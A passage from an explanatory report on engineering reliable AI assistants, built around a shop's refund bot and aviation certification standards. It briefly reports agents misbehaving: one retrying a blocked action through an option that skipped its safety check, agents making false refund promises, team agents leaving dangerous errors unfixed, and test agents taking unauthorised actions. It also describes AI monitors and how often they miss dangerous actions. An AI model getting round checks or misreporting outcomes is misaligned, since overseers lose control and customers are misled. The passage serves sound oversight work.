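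A drift alarm can also come from an ordinary bug. According to the software company Hex, the machine-learning engineer Chip Huyen has pointed out that internal errors cause much of what looks like drift. If the share of gifts suddenly falls to zero, the most likely explanation is a broken field on the order form, and the shop should check for that before retraining a model.

Reading the conversations would often show whether the service is failing, but customers may have written about their health, money or families. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The company has a tool, Anthropic Insights, that groups conversations by subject and reports only descriptions and counts. These might reveal a surge in complaints about forgetfulness, but engineers usually need the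 exact messages to reproduce a fault. The shop could ask customers for permission to read a conversation when they report a bad reply, and keep sentinel messages that contain no personal details.

### False alarms from repeated checking

False alarms add up in daily monitoring, as they do when testers check a result after every batch. If each daily check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the shop can expect about 18 false alarms a year from one measure, and about one a day from 20 measures. Staff may then start ignoring the alarms, as engineers at Google did with flaky tests. Chen and colleagues found that 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised in Microsoft's generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in its other services.

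Pan and colleagues recommend sequential change detection, a family of methods designed for continuous checking. One of the oldest, the cumulative sum, keeps a running total that rises with each wrong decision and falls slightly with each right one. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%, the shop could use these rules:

```
wrong decision:   add ln(0.03 / 0.02) = 0.405
right decision:   subtract ln(0.98 / 0.97) = 0.0103, but never go below 0
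alarm:            when the total reaches 4
```

If the decisions are independent, this method gives about one false alarm per 30,000 judged decisions and detects the rise after about 1,400 on average. It needs fewer cases than the comparison of two versions because it assumes the shop already knows its normal failure rate. If staff judge 20 decisions a day, the shop will have a false alarm about every four years but will typically take 70 days to notice the rise. If a grader judges all 200 daily decisions, the shop could notice within about a week but would have a false alarm about every five months. The grader's mistakes would lengthen the delay, and a change in the grader could set off the alarm even if the assistant was working as well as before.

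## Limiting the damage with conventional code and redundancy

If a monitoring program takes 70 days to detect a rise in errors, the shop pays wrong refunds for 70 days. The shop can reduce the harm by assuming the assistant will make mistakes and limiting what each mistake can do. In this design, the model proposes an action, and a guard, conventional code outside the model, allows or blocks it.

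### Moving the rule back into code

The £4,821 refund could happen only because the assistant chose the amount. Understanding a customer's message takes a language model, but counting days and looking up a price don't, so the shop can take those jobs away from the model. It can require structured output, which means that the model fills in fixed fields instead of writing free text. The model names the order, the item and one of four reasons: "changed mind", "gift", "damaged in post" or "other". Code does the rest:

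```
def handle(order_id, item, reason):          # the model fills in these three
    order = find_order(order_id)
    if order is None or order.customer != signed_in_customer:
        return "pass to staff"
    if reason == "other" or order.refunded:
        return "pass to staff"
    if today() > last_refund_day(order, reason):
        return "refuse and offer a review"
    return pay(order.card, order.price_of(item))
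```

The function `last_refund_day` holds the shop's deadlines for ordinary purchases, gifts and damaged parcels. The price and the card come from the order record. This removes some errors completely and leaves others untouched:

| Error by the model | Effect after the redesign |
|---|---|
| Copies the order number into the amount | None, because the model no longer supplies an amount |
| Miscounts the days | None, because the code counts them |
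| Picks the wrong one of a customer's two orders | The customer gets the wrong amount, up to the price of that item |
| Labels an unwanted kettle "damaged in post" | The code applies the wrong deadline |
| Turns away an eligible customer without filling in the form | The customer gets no refund, because the code never runs |
| Promises a refund that the code has refused | The customer gets a false promise |

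The guard also sends some valid refund requests to staff, because the person returning a gift often isn't the person who bought it and so fails the check on the customer's account. At 200 requests a day, that could mean about four gift returns a day in most months and 40 in January.

When a guard rejects a proposal, it can return the reason to the model. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a customer who wanted a $989.70 refund to a credit card for an order paid for with a gift card. The guard checked the proposed refund against the payment record and blocked it. The agent explained the policy, the customer accepted a refund to the gift card, and the guard allowed the second proposal.

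False promises are harder to prevent because they appear in the text of the reply. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a customer demands a refund above the agent's limit. The agent can fail by promising the money or by claiming to have passed the request to the finance department. No payment limit would prevent either. The shop could use code to write the sentence that announces the decision, but the model might still contradict it elsewhere in the reply. Such errors can be expensive. Pan and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation.

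### Permissions, delays and human approval

A guard can have bugs too, so the shop should also limit what the assistant's account can do. Pan and colleagues suggest restricting an agent's authority as if the agent were an untrusted service account, a login for a program that nobody has vetted. The shop's payment company could give the assistant an account that can refund past purchases but can't make any other payment, with a limit of £8,000 a day if refunds normally come to £4,500. If every other check failed, the shop would lose at most £8,000 that day.

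Making actions reversible also helps. If the shop holds each refund for two hours before sending it, staff can cancel a batch of bad ones. The shop can't take back an email it has sent to a customer, so emails may deserve a stricter check than their cost suggests.

People asked to approve every action often approve dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the program's requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

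People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Staff at the shop would therefore probably do better with a few doubtful cases a day, chosen by a rule or a confidence cutoff, than with 200 approval requests.

### A simpler system to fall back on

Aerospace engineers have a well-developed version of this design, called the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains, one controller performs well but isn't guaranteed to be safe. A second, simpler controller is safe, and a monitor switches between them. The simple controller doesn't have to match the other's abilities, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental. For example,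 it might only keep an aircraft level, whereas the other plans a route.

The safety argument then depends on the monitor and the simple controller, and engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network. But the monitor has to act while the simple controller can still bring the aircraft back to safety. Some monitors therefore calculate which positions and speeds the aircraft could reach in the next few moments, and switch to the simple controller before any of them is unsafe.

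The shop's fallback could be a web form that asks for an order number and a reason and sends anything unusual to staff. The shop might switch a customer to the form after the guard has rejected three proposals in a row. Claude Code has a similar rule and returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The shop's problem is easier than the aircraft's in one respect, because a refund can be delayed until the next day.

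### What a guard gains and costs

Suppose 2% of the refunds an assistant proposes break a rule, and a guard independently catches 95% of them:

```
violations that get through = 0.02 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.001, or 0.1%
```

Out of 1,000 proposed refunds, 20 are bad, and the guard stops 19. Whether the guard is worth using depends on how many of the 980 good refunds it also stops. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a language model wrote the code that checked an airline agent's actions against policy. The code wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct actions at first, and 1.4% after the model had reviewed examples of the violations its code reported. At those rates, the shop would block 111 or 14 good refunds, respectively. Blocking 111 good refunds to stop 19 bad ones would be worthwhile only if the bad ones were very expensive.

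Reducing false alarms often means missing more violations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that automatically checks agents' actions in two stages. The quick first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones that agents had attempted in real sessions. When a slower second stage reviewed the actions the first had flagged, the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate of the two-stage check could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

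The most detailed results for a guard in conventional code come from Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*. Their program uses a language model to turn a written customer-service policy into rules, and ordinary code then applies the rules to each action. They tested it with a fairly small model on τ²-bench:

| | Airline, no guard | Airline, guard | Retail, no guard | Retail, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
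| Actions that changed records | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Actions that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Actions that followed it | 119 | 113 | 423 | 542 |

The last row, which is derived from the other two, shows that the guard did not achieve this by stopping the agent from working, and in retail the number of permitted actions rose. The violation rates cover only the parts of the policy that the researchers wrote as rules. The airline rate without a guard falls to 36.8% under a looser reading of when the agent needs the customer's confirmation.

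Many of the model's draft rules were unusable. One turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers, until the customer was authenticated. Yu and colleagues had to repair or discard 37% of the draft airline rules for structural faults like this. Another check replays the rules on old conversations to see whether they block actions in successful runs. During development, it caught a rule that refused 95.9% of the relevant actions in those runs.

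### When the guard and the model miss the same cases

The figure of 0.1% assumes that the guard is as good at catching the assistant's real violations as it was at catching the ones in the test. That often won't be true. Suppose half of the bad refunds break a rule that nobody at the shop has written down. The rule is missing from both the prompt and the guard, so the guard catches none of these:

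```
violations that get through = 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0105, or 1.05%
```

This is ten times the original estimate, although the guard still catches 95% of the violations it was built for. A guard can also enforce a bad rule more strictly than the model would have. If the shop had never thought about damaged parcels, the model might have made a sensible exception for the one that arrived crushed on day 35, but the code would refuse every time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives formal guarantees for such a guard, but only if the policy faithfully states what its users intend. The guard therefore needs a specification, and people used machine learning because they didn't have one. But the guard needs only a partial one, so the shop can write "never refund more than the price paid" without knowing how to answer every customer.

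Even a complete rule may depend on facts that the guard can't easily get. *PolicyGuide* (2026) classified the 28 requirements in τ²-bench's retail policy and found that code could check none of them from the proposed action alone. Fourteen needed a record from the database, 13 needed something from the conversation, such as whether the customer had said yes, and one needed both. If the guard relies on a language model to read the conversation, that model may misread the same message that the assistant misread.

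Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous commands shows how two checks can miss the same commands. The automatic check allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands. If human mistakes had been independent of the check's mistakes, people would have stopped about 16 of those, but they stopped only six.

### Voting among several models

The shop might instead ask three models whether a customer qualifies and follow the majority. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them are:

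```
3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%
```

If all three models fail on the same requests, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the shop has paid three times as much without reducing errors. Real models' errors will usually overlap only partly. Suppose all three models fail on the same 4% of requests, and each has an independent 6.25% chance of error on the rest, so that each is still wrong 10% of the time overall. The majority is then wrong 5.1% of the time, and adding a hundred more models of the same kind couldn't bring that below 4%.

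Engineers had the same hope for conventional programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other, then ran each program on the same million random tests.

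Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 127 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. The students had made similar mistakes in the hard parts. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, several students tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

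Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly to the experiment, and Knight and Leveson later responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment covered only one problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the common mistakes. It showed that engineers can't calculate the benefit of voting by assuming that versions fail independently, though voting may still be useful. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption where failures must be extremely rare.

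### Language models that fail together

Language models have even more in common than students on similar courses, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A shop that picks the three best models on the market may therefore get less variety than it expects.

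*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) in effect repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by twelve models. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved without any error from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, the 44% fell to 24%. Changing the prompt made hardly any difference.

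Copies of one model are particularly poor checks on each other. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested pairs of agents built on the same model. One agent failed 39.4% of its tasks and the other 37.2%. They failed together on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. In some of these tests, one agent passed its work to the other, which could explain part of the overlap, but the pattern also appeared when the agents worked in parallel. Pan and colleagues warn engineers not to multiply the failure rates of separate agents unless they have evidence that the failures are independent.

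Copies of a better model can still make the same mistakes. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model had to work out what a teammate believed in the card game Hanabi. When the teammate had received a hint, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. The chance that all three copies were wrong differed much less, at 16% for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Opus 5.5. Three copies of Opus 5.5 were equivalent to about 1.1 independent observers.

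Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the share of questions that every available model gets wrong, which limits any method that picks one of the models' answers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so even a perfect way of choosing among their answers would have been right at most 94.8% of the time. Chen also proved that this share can't be worked out from how often pairs of models fail together, so a team has to measure it directly.

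A vote can even be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong often outvoted those that were right.

Voting still helps with random variation in a single model's answers, and a disagreement between two different models is a good reason to involve staff. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a group of models, whatever its size, judges against a specification that it did not write and cannot question. Three models given the rule "within 30 days of purchase" may all reject the claim for the crushed parcel.

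### Why agents in a team check less

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing a task among several agents can weaken checks, even though each agent can notice the others' mistakes. The researchers asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. No program could do both, because treating even the 27 patients needed to reach 95% brought the average to $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

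A single agent wrote some of the programs, and teams wrote the others, with a manager agent dividing the work among eight coding agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A good result from one agent, or from a team on another task, is therefore weak evidence about how a new team will behave.

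Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social-psychology term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its dangerous errors. When they found one, they were more likely to leave it unfixed because it lay outside their assigned part. These differences in testing, finding and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the news task. This kind of analysis can't prove a cause, and a language model did the labelling, but the results of attempts to repair the teams also support this explanation.

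Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either, and a group chat helped only some models. Putting one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, worked better. Adding a written safety specification that the manager shared with everyone made this the most reliable remedy. The combination brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, but for one model it closed only part of the gap on the news task.

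All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may behave differently. Still, if the shop uses separate agents to read messages, find orders and make payments, it should make one of them responsible for checking that the customer got the right result. That agent can also be wrong, so the shop should keep its payment limits.

### Whether guards make variation unimportant

In *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter*, Sklar (2026) describes giving up an earlier objection to building software with language models, which was that unpredictable output is a severe limitation for work that needs exact results. But a result can be exact even if the way of producing it varies, as when two programmers write different code that does the same thing. Sklar recommends giving agents tested, deterministic tools for the exact work. The redesigned refund assistant follows this advice, so variation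 in the model can no longer change how it counts days or sets the refund amount.

The opposing view is that an agent with enough freedom can always do something its rules don't cover. The shop's assistant has one way to pay a refund, but a programming agent can write and run any program. A rule against deleting files is little use if the agent can write a script that deletes them. One of the incidents that Anthropic says led it to build its automatic check involved an agent that retried after a failed safety check, using an option that skipped the check. The company blocks some broad permissions with fixed rules but accepts that any such list "will inevitably be incomplete". It therefore has a language model judge the rest, which brings back the problem of a check that is sometimes wrong.

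However, rules can cover more cases if they restrict effects instead of commands. Palumbo and colleagues track where information came from, so a single rule can stop an agent that has read an untrusted document from sending a secret to an outsider, however the agent words the message. In a simulated bank, Yu and colleagues needed only three rules to stop payments to an attacker's account across nine types of attack. Attackers succeeded 46.5% of the time without the rules and never with them. However, the agent completed only 70.8% of its ordinary tasks with the rules, compared with 79.2% without them. One rule also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only on the bill.

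Guards therefore work best where people can list the effects they want to prevent, as with payments. They help much less with a customer-service reply or a large programming task, where the harmful results are too varied to list. Sklar's argument has a gap even for payments, because the exact tools still depend on the model for their input. If an unwanted parcel arrived crushed on day 35, the model might label the customer's message "damaged in post" in the morning and label the same message "changed mind" in the evening. The code would apply the right deadline for each label, so it would pay the refund in the morning and refuse it in the evening.

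## Reliability engineering and certification for learned systems

Payment limits reduce what a mistake can cost the shop, but the owner still has to decide whether the assistant is dependable enough to answer customers without staff involved. Engineers who design aircraft and power stations face similar decisions and use reliability engineering, a set of methods for estimating and reducing how often a product fails. Pan and colleagues adapt these methods to AI systems.

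### What a reliability claim contains

Nobody can check the statement "the assistant is 99% reliable" as it stands. A usable claim also needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs, tools and conditions it covers), a period and evidence. The shop's claim might look like this:

| Part | The shop's version |
|---|---|
| Failure | Refusing an eligible customer or paying an ineligible one |
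| Operating envelope | Messages in English about website orders under £200, with one named version of the model, prompt and tools |
| Period and rate | Fewer than 1% of requests from March to May |
| Evidence | Staff judged 1,500 randomly chosen requests from February and found eight failures |

Eight failures in 1,500 are just few enough for 95% confidence that February's rate was below 1%. Applying that result to the spring assumes that nothing in the envelope changes.

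The period matters because even very rare failures become likely over enough requests. Suppose each request has an independent one in 100,000 chance of sending money to a stranger, and the shop handles 200 requests a day:

```
chance of no such payment = (1 − p)^n
three months: 0.99999^18,400 = 83%
one year:     0.99999^73,000 = 48%
```

Pan and colleagues' definition of failure also covers how the system reached its result. An unauthorised action or a privacy breach counts as a failure even if the customer gets the right decision. A right answer based on unsound reasoning also counts, as when the assistant grants a refund that was due, but does so because it misread the month. This last rule is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model may produce its written reasoning after it has reached its answer.

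### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels. If a shop's AI assistant misreads "the 3rd", a technical component has failed. If it retries a broken order lookup all night, the fault is in its operational loop, the cycle of choosing an action, checking the result and deciding whether to stop. If it sends one customer another's address, its conduct has gone beyond what the shop authorised. The remaining level covers faults in how several agents work together and failures of governance, such as not retesting the assistant after the provider replaces the model.

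One incident can involve all four levels. In the cybersecurity tests where agents attacked real systems, Pan and colleagues count four separate failures: the route to the internet, the agent's failure to stop, its unauthorised actions and the weak oversight of the test. The levels help to find missing safeguards, but a count of failures by level could include the same incident four times.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

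Before a product is in use, engineers list the ways it could fail, with the cause, effect and means of detection for each. This is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). For hardware, the list of parts is a good starting point because a valve can stick open or shut, and past records may show how often it does. For conventional code, engineers can ask what would happen if each function returned a wrong value. A language model is a single part with a huge range of possible failures, so the analysis also has to cover its tools, memory and conduct. Three rows for the redesigned refund assistant might be:

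| Failure and level | Likely cause | Effect | How the shop would notice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels an unwanted kettle "damaged in post" (component) | Vague message | The code applies the wrong deadline | The share of "damaged" labels rises, or staff find errors in a weekly sample | Ask for a photograph |
| Keeps retrying a failed order lookup (loop) | Tool outage and no retry limit | The customer gets no answer | Tool errors and unusually long runs | Stop after three attempts and offer the web form |
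| Promises a refund that the code refused (conduct) | The model tries to calm an angry customer | A false promise, and perhaps compensation | A program compares replies with payment records | Hold the reply until staff have read it |

Engineers then rank the rows by risk. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. By this measure, a £20 error on 1% of requests is as risky as a £2,000 error on 0.01%, since both cost an average of 20p a request. The shop could absorb the small errors more easily, so it still needs separate limits for severe failures.

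### Accelerated testing

Engineers have to convert the results of a test under stress back to normal use, and for hardware, physics often provides a way. Heat speeds up many of the reactions that wear out a chip, and the Arrhenius equation estimates by how much. In the equation, E is the energy a reaction needs, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin:

```
acceleration = exp( (E / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test) )
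```

If E is 0.7 electronvolts, 1,000 hours at 125°C cause about as much wear as 78,000 hours at 55°C, or nearly nine years.

Pan and colleagues describe three ways to accelerate AI testing: running more tasks, making the inputs harder and making the surroundings worse. The shop could run 10,000 past messages overnight instead of waiting 50 days for that many customers, and the failure rate would still apply to ordinary customers. But if the assistant fails on 12% of deliberately confusing messages, no equation converts that into a rate for ordinary customers, because the shop would also have to know how common such messages are. Stress tests can still show whether performance declines gradually or collapses, and whether the alarms and the handover to staff work.

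### Failure reports and repairs

Once a product is in use, a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) keeps each failure report open until someone has found the cause, corrected it and confirmed that the correction worked. The correction might be a stronger bracket in hardware or an edited line in code. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues also count retraining, a revised policy or narrower permissions as corrections.

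Confirming such a repair requires comparing failure rates. Suppose the assistant picked the wrong order 12 times in 6,000 requests before a change to its prompt and five times in the next 6,000. If the change had no effect, chance would still produce a split at least this favourable about 7% of the time, so the shop should keep the report open a little longer.

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers repair it. The classic growth models for hardware and software generally assume that most repairs remove a fault without adding others. Retraining can damage a machine-learning model's existing abilities, so engineers have to measure reliability growth after each update. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by Faddi and others in which a classifier's accuracy sometimes fell and then recovered as researchers retrained it on distorted images.

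### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

To measure growth, engineers need to know how much the system was used, which they call its exposure. Pan and colleagues show this with 479 disengagements, occasions when a test car left autonomous mode, on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. For each company, they fitted

```
expected disengagements in a month = miles driven × exp(a + b × month)
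```

where a sets the starting rate and exp(b) is the factor by which the rate changes each month.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1%, could be chance |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8%, could be chance |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much farther. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements, but its rate was seven times Waymo's. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent random events would. After Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to allow for this, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's small improvement from no change.

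Disengagements are an imperfect measure of danger. A disengagement is not a crash, and the records omit dangerous driving in which nobody took over. A company's disengagement rate could also fall because its cars moved to easier roads.

For an agent, the unit of exposure might be a task-hour or a tool call, and the choice can change which version appears more reliable. Suppose one version of the assistant fails 10 times in 5,000 requests while making 15,000 tool calls, and the next fails 12 times in 5,000 requests while making 30,000. Failures rose 20% per request but fell 40% per tool call. The shop should use requests, since customers don't care how many tools the assistant called.

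### When evidence expires

If the shop's provider replaces the model on 10 April, the February tests were done on a system the shop no longer runs. This problem is milder in conventional engineering, where a test of one bearing is good evidence about identical bearings. Zhou notes that in regulated fields, a company may have to reassess a product or notify the regulator if an update significantly changes how the product behaves.

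Pan and colleagues propose treating every update to the model, prompt or tools as a repair, with a version number and a comparison of failure rates before and after. They apply the same rule to systems that modify themselves, and want a person to confirm any change with serious consequences. Failure rates would be hard to compare for a system that updates itself often, because each version might handle too few requests.

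### What certification requires of code

For aircraft software, certification adds a regulator's approval and much stricter demands for evidence. The main standard, DO-178C, grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. For the more critical levels, engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also trace the code back to a requirement, which exposes code that no requirement calls for. Measuring coverage helps find such code too, because a line that no requirement-based test runs may be unnecessary or lack a written requirement.

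In the refund function, a reviewer can trace `<= 30` to the rule that day 30 counts. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that engineers can't trace a neural network's weights to requirements in this way, and that a single test can reach 100% coverage. Neither tracing nor coverage can therefore reveal unintended behaviour in a network.

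The car industry's ISO 26262 also requires traceability and recommends coverage measures that become stricter as the risk rises. But it addresses hazards caused by malfunctions, and a pedestrian detector can work as designed and still miss a child in an unusual costume. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise from a system's limited abilities, without any malfunction.

### New rules for learned aircraft systems

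SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, have been working on a joint standard since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The standard adds a machine-learning stage between the design of the whole aircraft system and the ordinary development of software and hardware. Engineers write requirements for the learned component, manage its data, train the model and verify it. They then build it into the aircraft's computers and check that it still performs as it did after training, because those computers can give different results from the ones used to train it.

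According to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which is based on the seventh draft of the standard, the first edition covers only models that are trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) and fixed before use. It also excludes software at levels A and B. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents are due in 2027.

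The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has meanwhile published its own guidance. It asks for "learning assurance", meaning planned evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new inputs. As Bezzecchi and colleagues report, one objective calls for a measurable limit on how much worse a model could do on new data. A simple statistical version, for n independent test cases and 95% confidence, is

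```
true error rate ≤ test error rate + sqrt( ln(1/0.05) / (2n) )
```

With 10,000 cases, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million cases. The formula assumes that the test cases come from the same source as real ones, so it does not cover a new kind of weather or runway.

EASA's rules for AI are still unfinished. The agency made its first formal proposal in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA also released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that may operate without a person present. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) notes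 that EASA's existing development process applies only to supervised learning and has drawn criticism.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications. In a trial project, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude. A conventional algorithm could do the same task but needed much more computation. The pilot makes the decision, so the software needed only level D. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The project shows that a learned component can fit within current certification, though this was a favourable case. The older algorithm could probably supply correct answers for testing, whereas the developers of a pedestrian detector would have no such source.

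Bezzecchi and colleagues also report the FAA's concern that ED-324 focuses on how developers build a model rather than on the finished product. The agency wants direct evidence about the deployed model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and whether the data cover every valid input.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires one. It lists many hazards and topics that the argument must address but sets no minimum level of performance. Its first edition appeared in 2020 and its third in 2023. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, data, the safety argument and monitoring in use. It is a publicly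 available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

Researchers at the University of York published the best-known method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case, AMLAS, in 2021. It has six stages. A mislabelled refund is a matter of money rather than safety, but the assistant's choice among four reasons for a return is a small classification task that shows how the stages work:

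| Stage | What the shop would have to show |
|---|---|
| Scope | A wrong reason can make the code apply the wrong deadline, and this may affect at most one request in 200 |
| Requirements | The model picks the right reason for at least 99.5% of requests, however customers word them |
| Data | Labelled messages cover all four reasons and the January gifts, and the final test messages are separate |
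| Model learning | The choice of model, training and prompt suits the task |
| Verification | People who didn't develop the system test it on messages its developers never saw |
| Deployment | The code receives the reason correctly, doubtful cases go to staff, and somebody records errors in use |

Setting out the argument this way makes its weak points easier to find. The shop bought its model and can't show what data the provider used or how the training went, so it has to rely more on its own tests and on the guard. The method also works better for the choice of a reason than for the free-text reply. Zhou observes that existing assurance work mostly concerns classifiers and perception systems and gives limited guidance for interactive assistants.

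A safety case can also become a way to defend a decision already made. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

### Whether established methods carry over

Pan and colleagues argue that reliability engineering still works for AI if engineers change what they measure. Rabanser and colleagues take a similar view. They derived their four dimensions of agent reliability from practice in aviation, nuclear power, cars and process control. The FAA's principles also favour existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate.

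Others think that learned systems need a new basis for assurance. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out to explain why engineers couldn't reliably use the existing standards for AI. In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) write that passing tests prove a deterministic system correct under the tested conditions, whereas tests of AI can only reduce uncertainty. They therefore want evaluation to run continuously, with investigations when scores decline, rather than only once before release.

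Pan and colleagues propose something similar to much of this programme under older names. Tests of conventional software also prove less than the contrast implies, so engineers of critical programs have needed evidence from the code as well.

The disagreement is therefore about what could replace that evidence for learned systems. Where failures have limited consequences, good measurements and a person or guard to catch mistakes may be enough, as in the Collins project. For levels A and B, the joint committee has not agreed on an answer. Its approach combines both views. The presentation treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or neither, but equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. A model can thus count as correct if it makes few enough mistakes.

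### Evidence that these programmes reduce failures

Some parts of these programmes have experimental support. In simulated airline service, for example, the guard built by Yu and colleagues prevented most policy violations. This does not show that a full reliability programme or a certificate makes systems fail less in use. Pan and colleagues describe their principles for handling information, memory and actions as "sound engineering practices rather than controls with quantified effects on field reliability". Most of the recent agent studies they draw on used simulated tasks or planted faults.

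The driving data come from real use, and the rates at Cruise and Pony AI clearly fell. But the analysis has no comparison group and can't separate better engineering from changes in routes or vehicles. ED-324 has no track record because nobody has yet been able to use the published standard.

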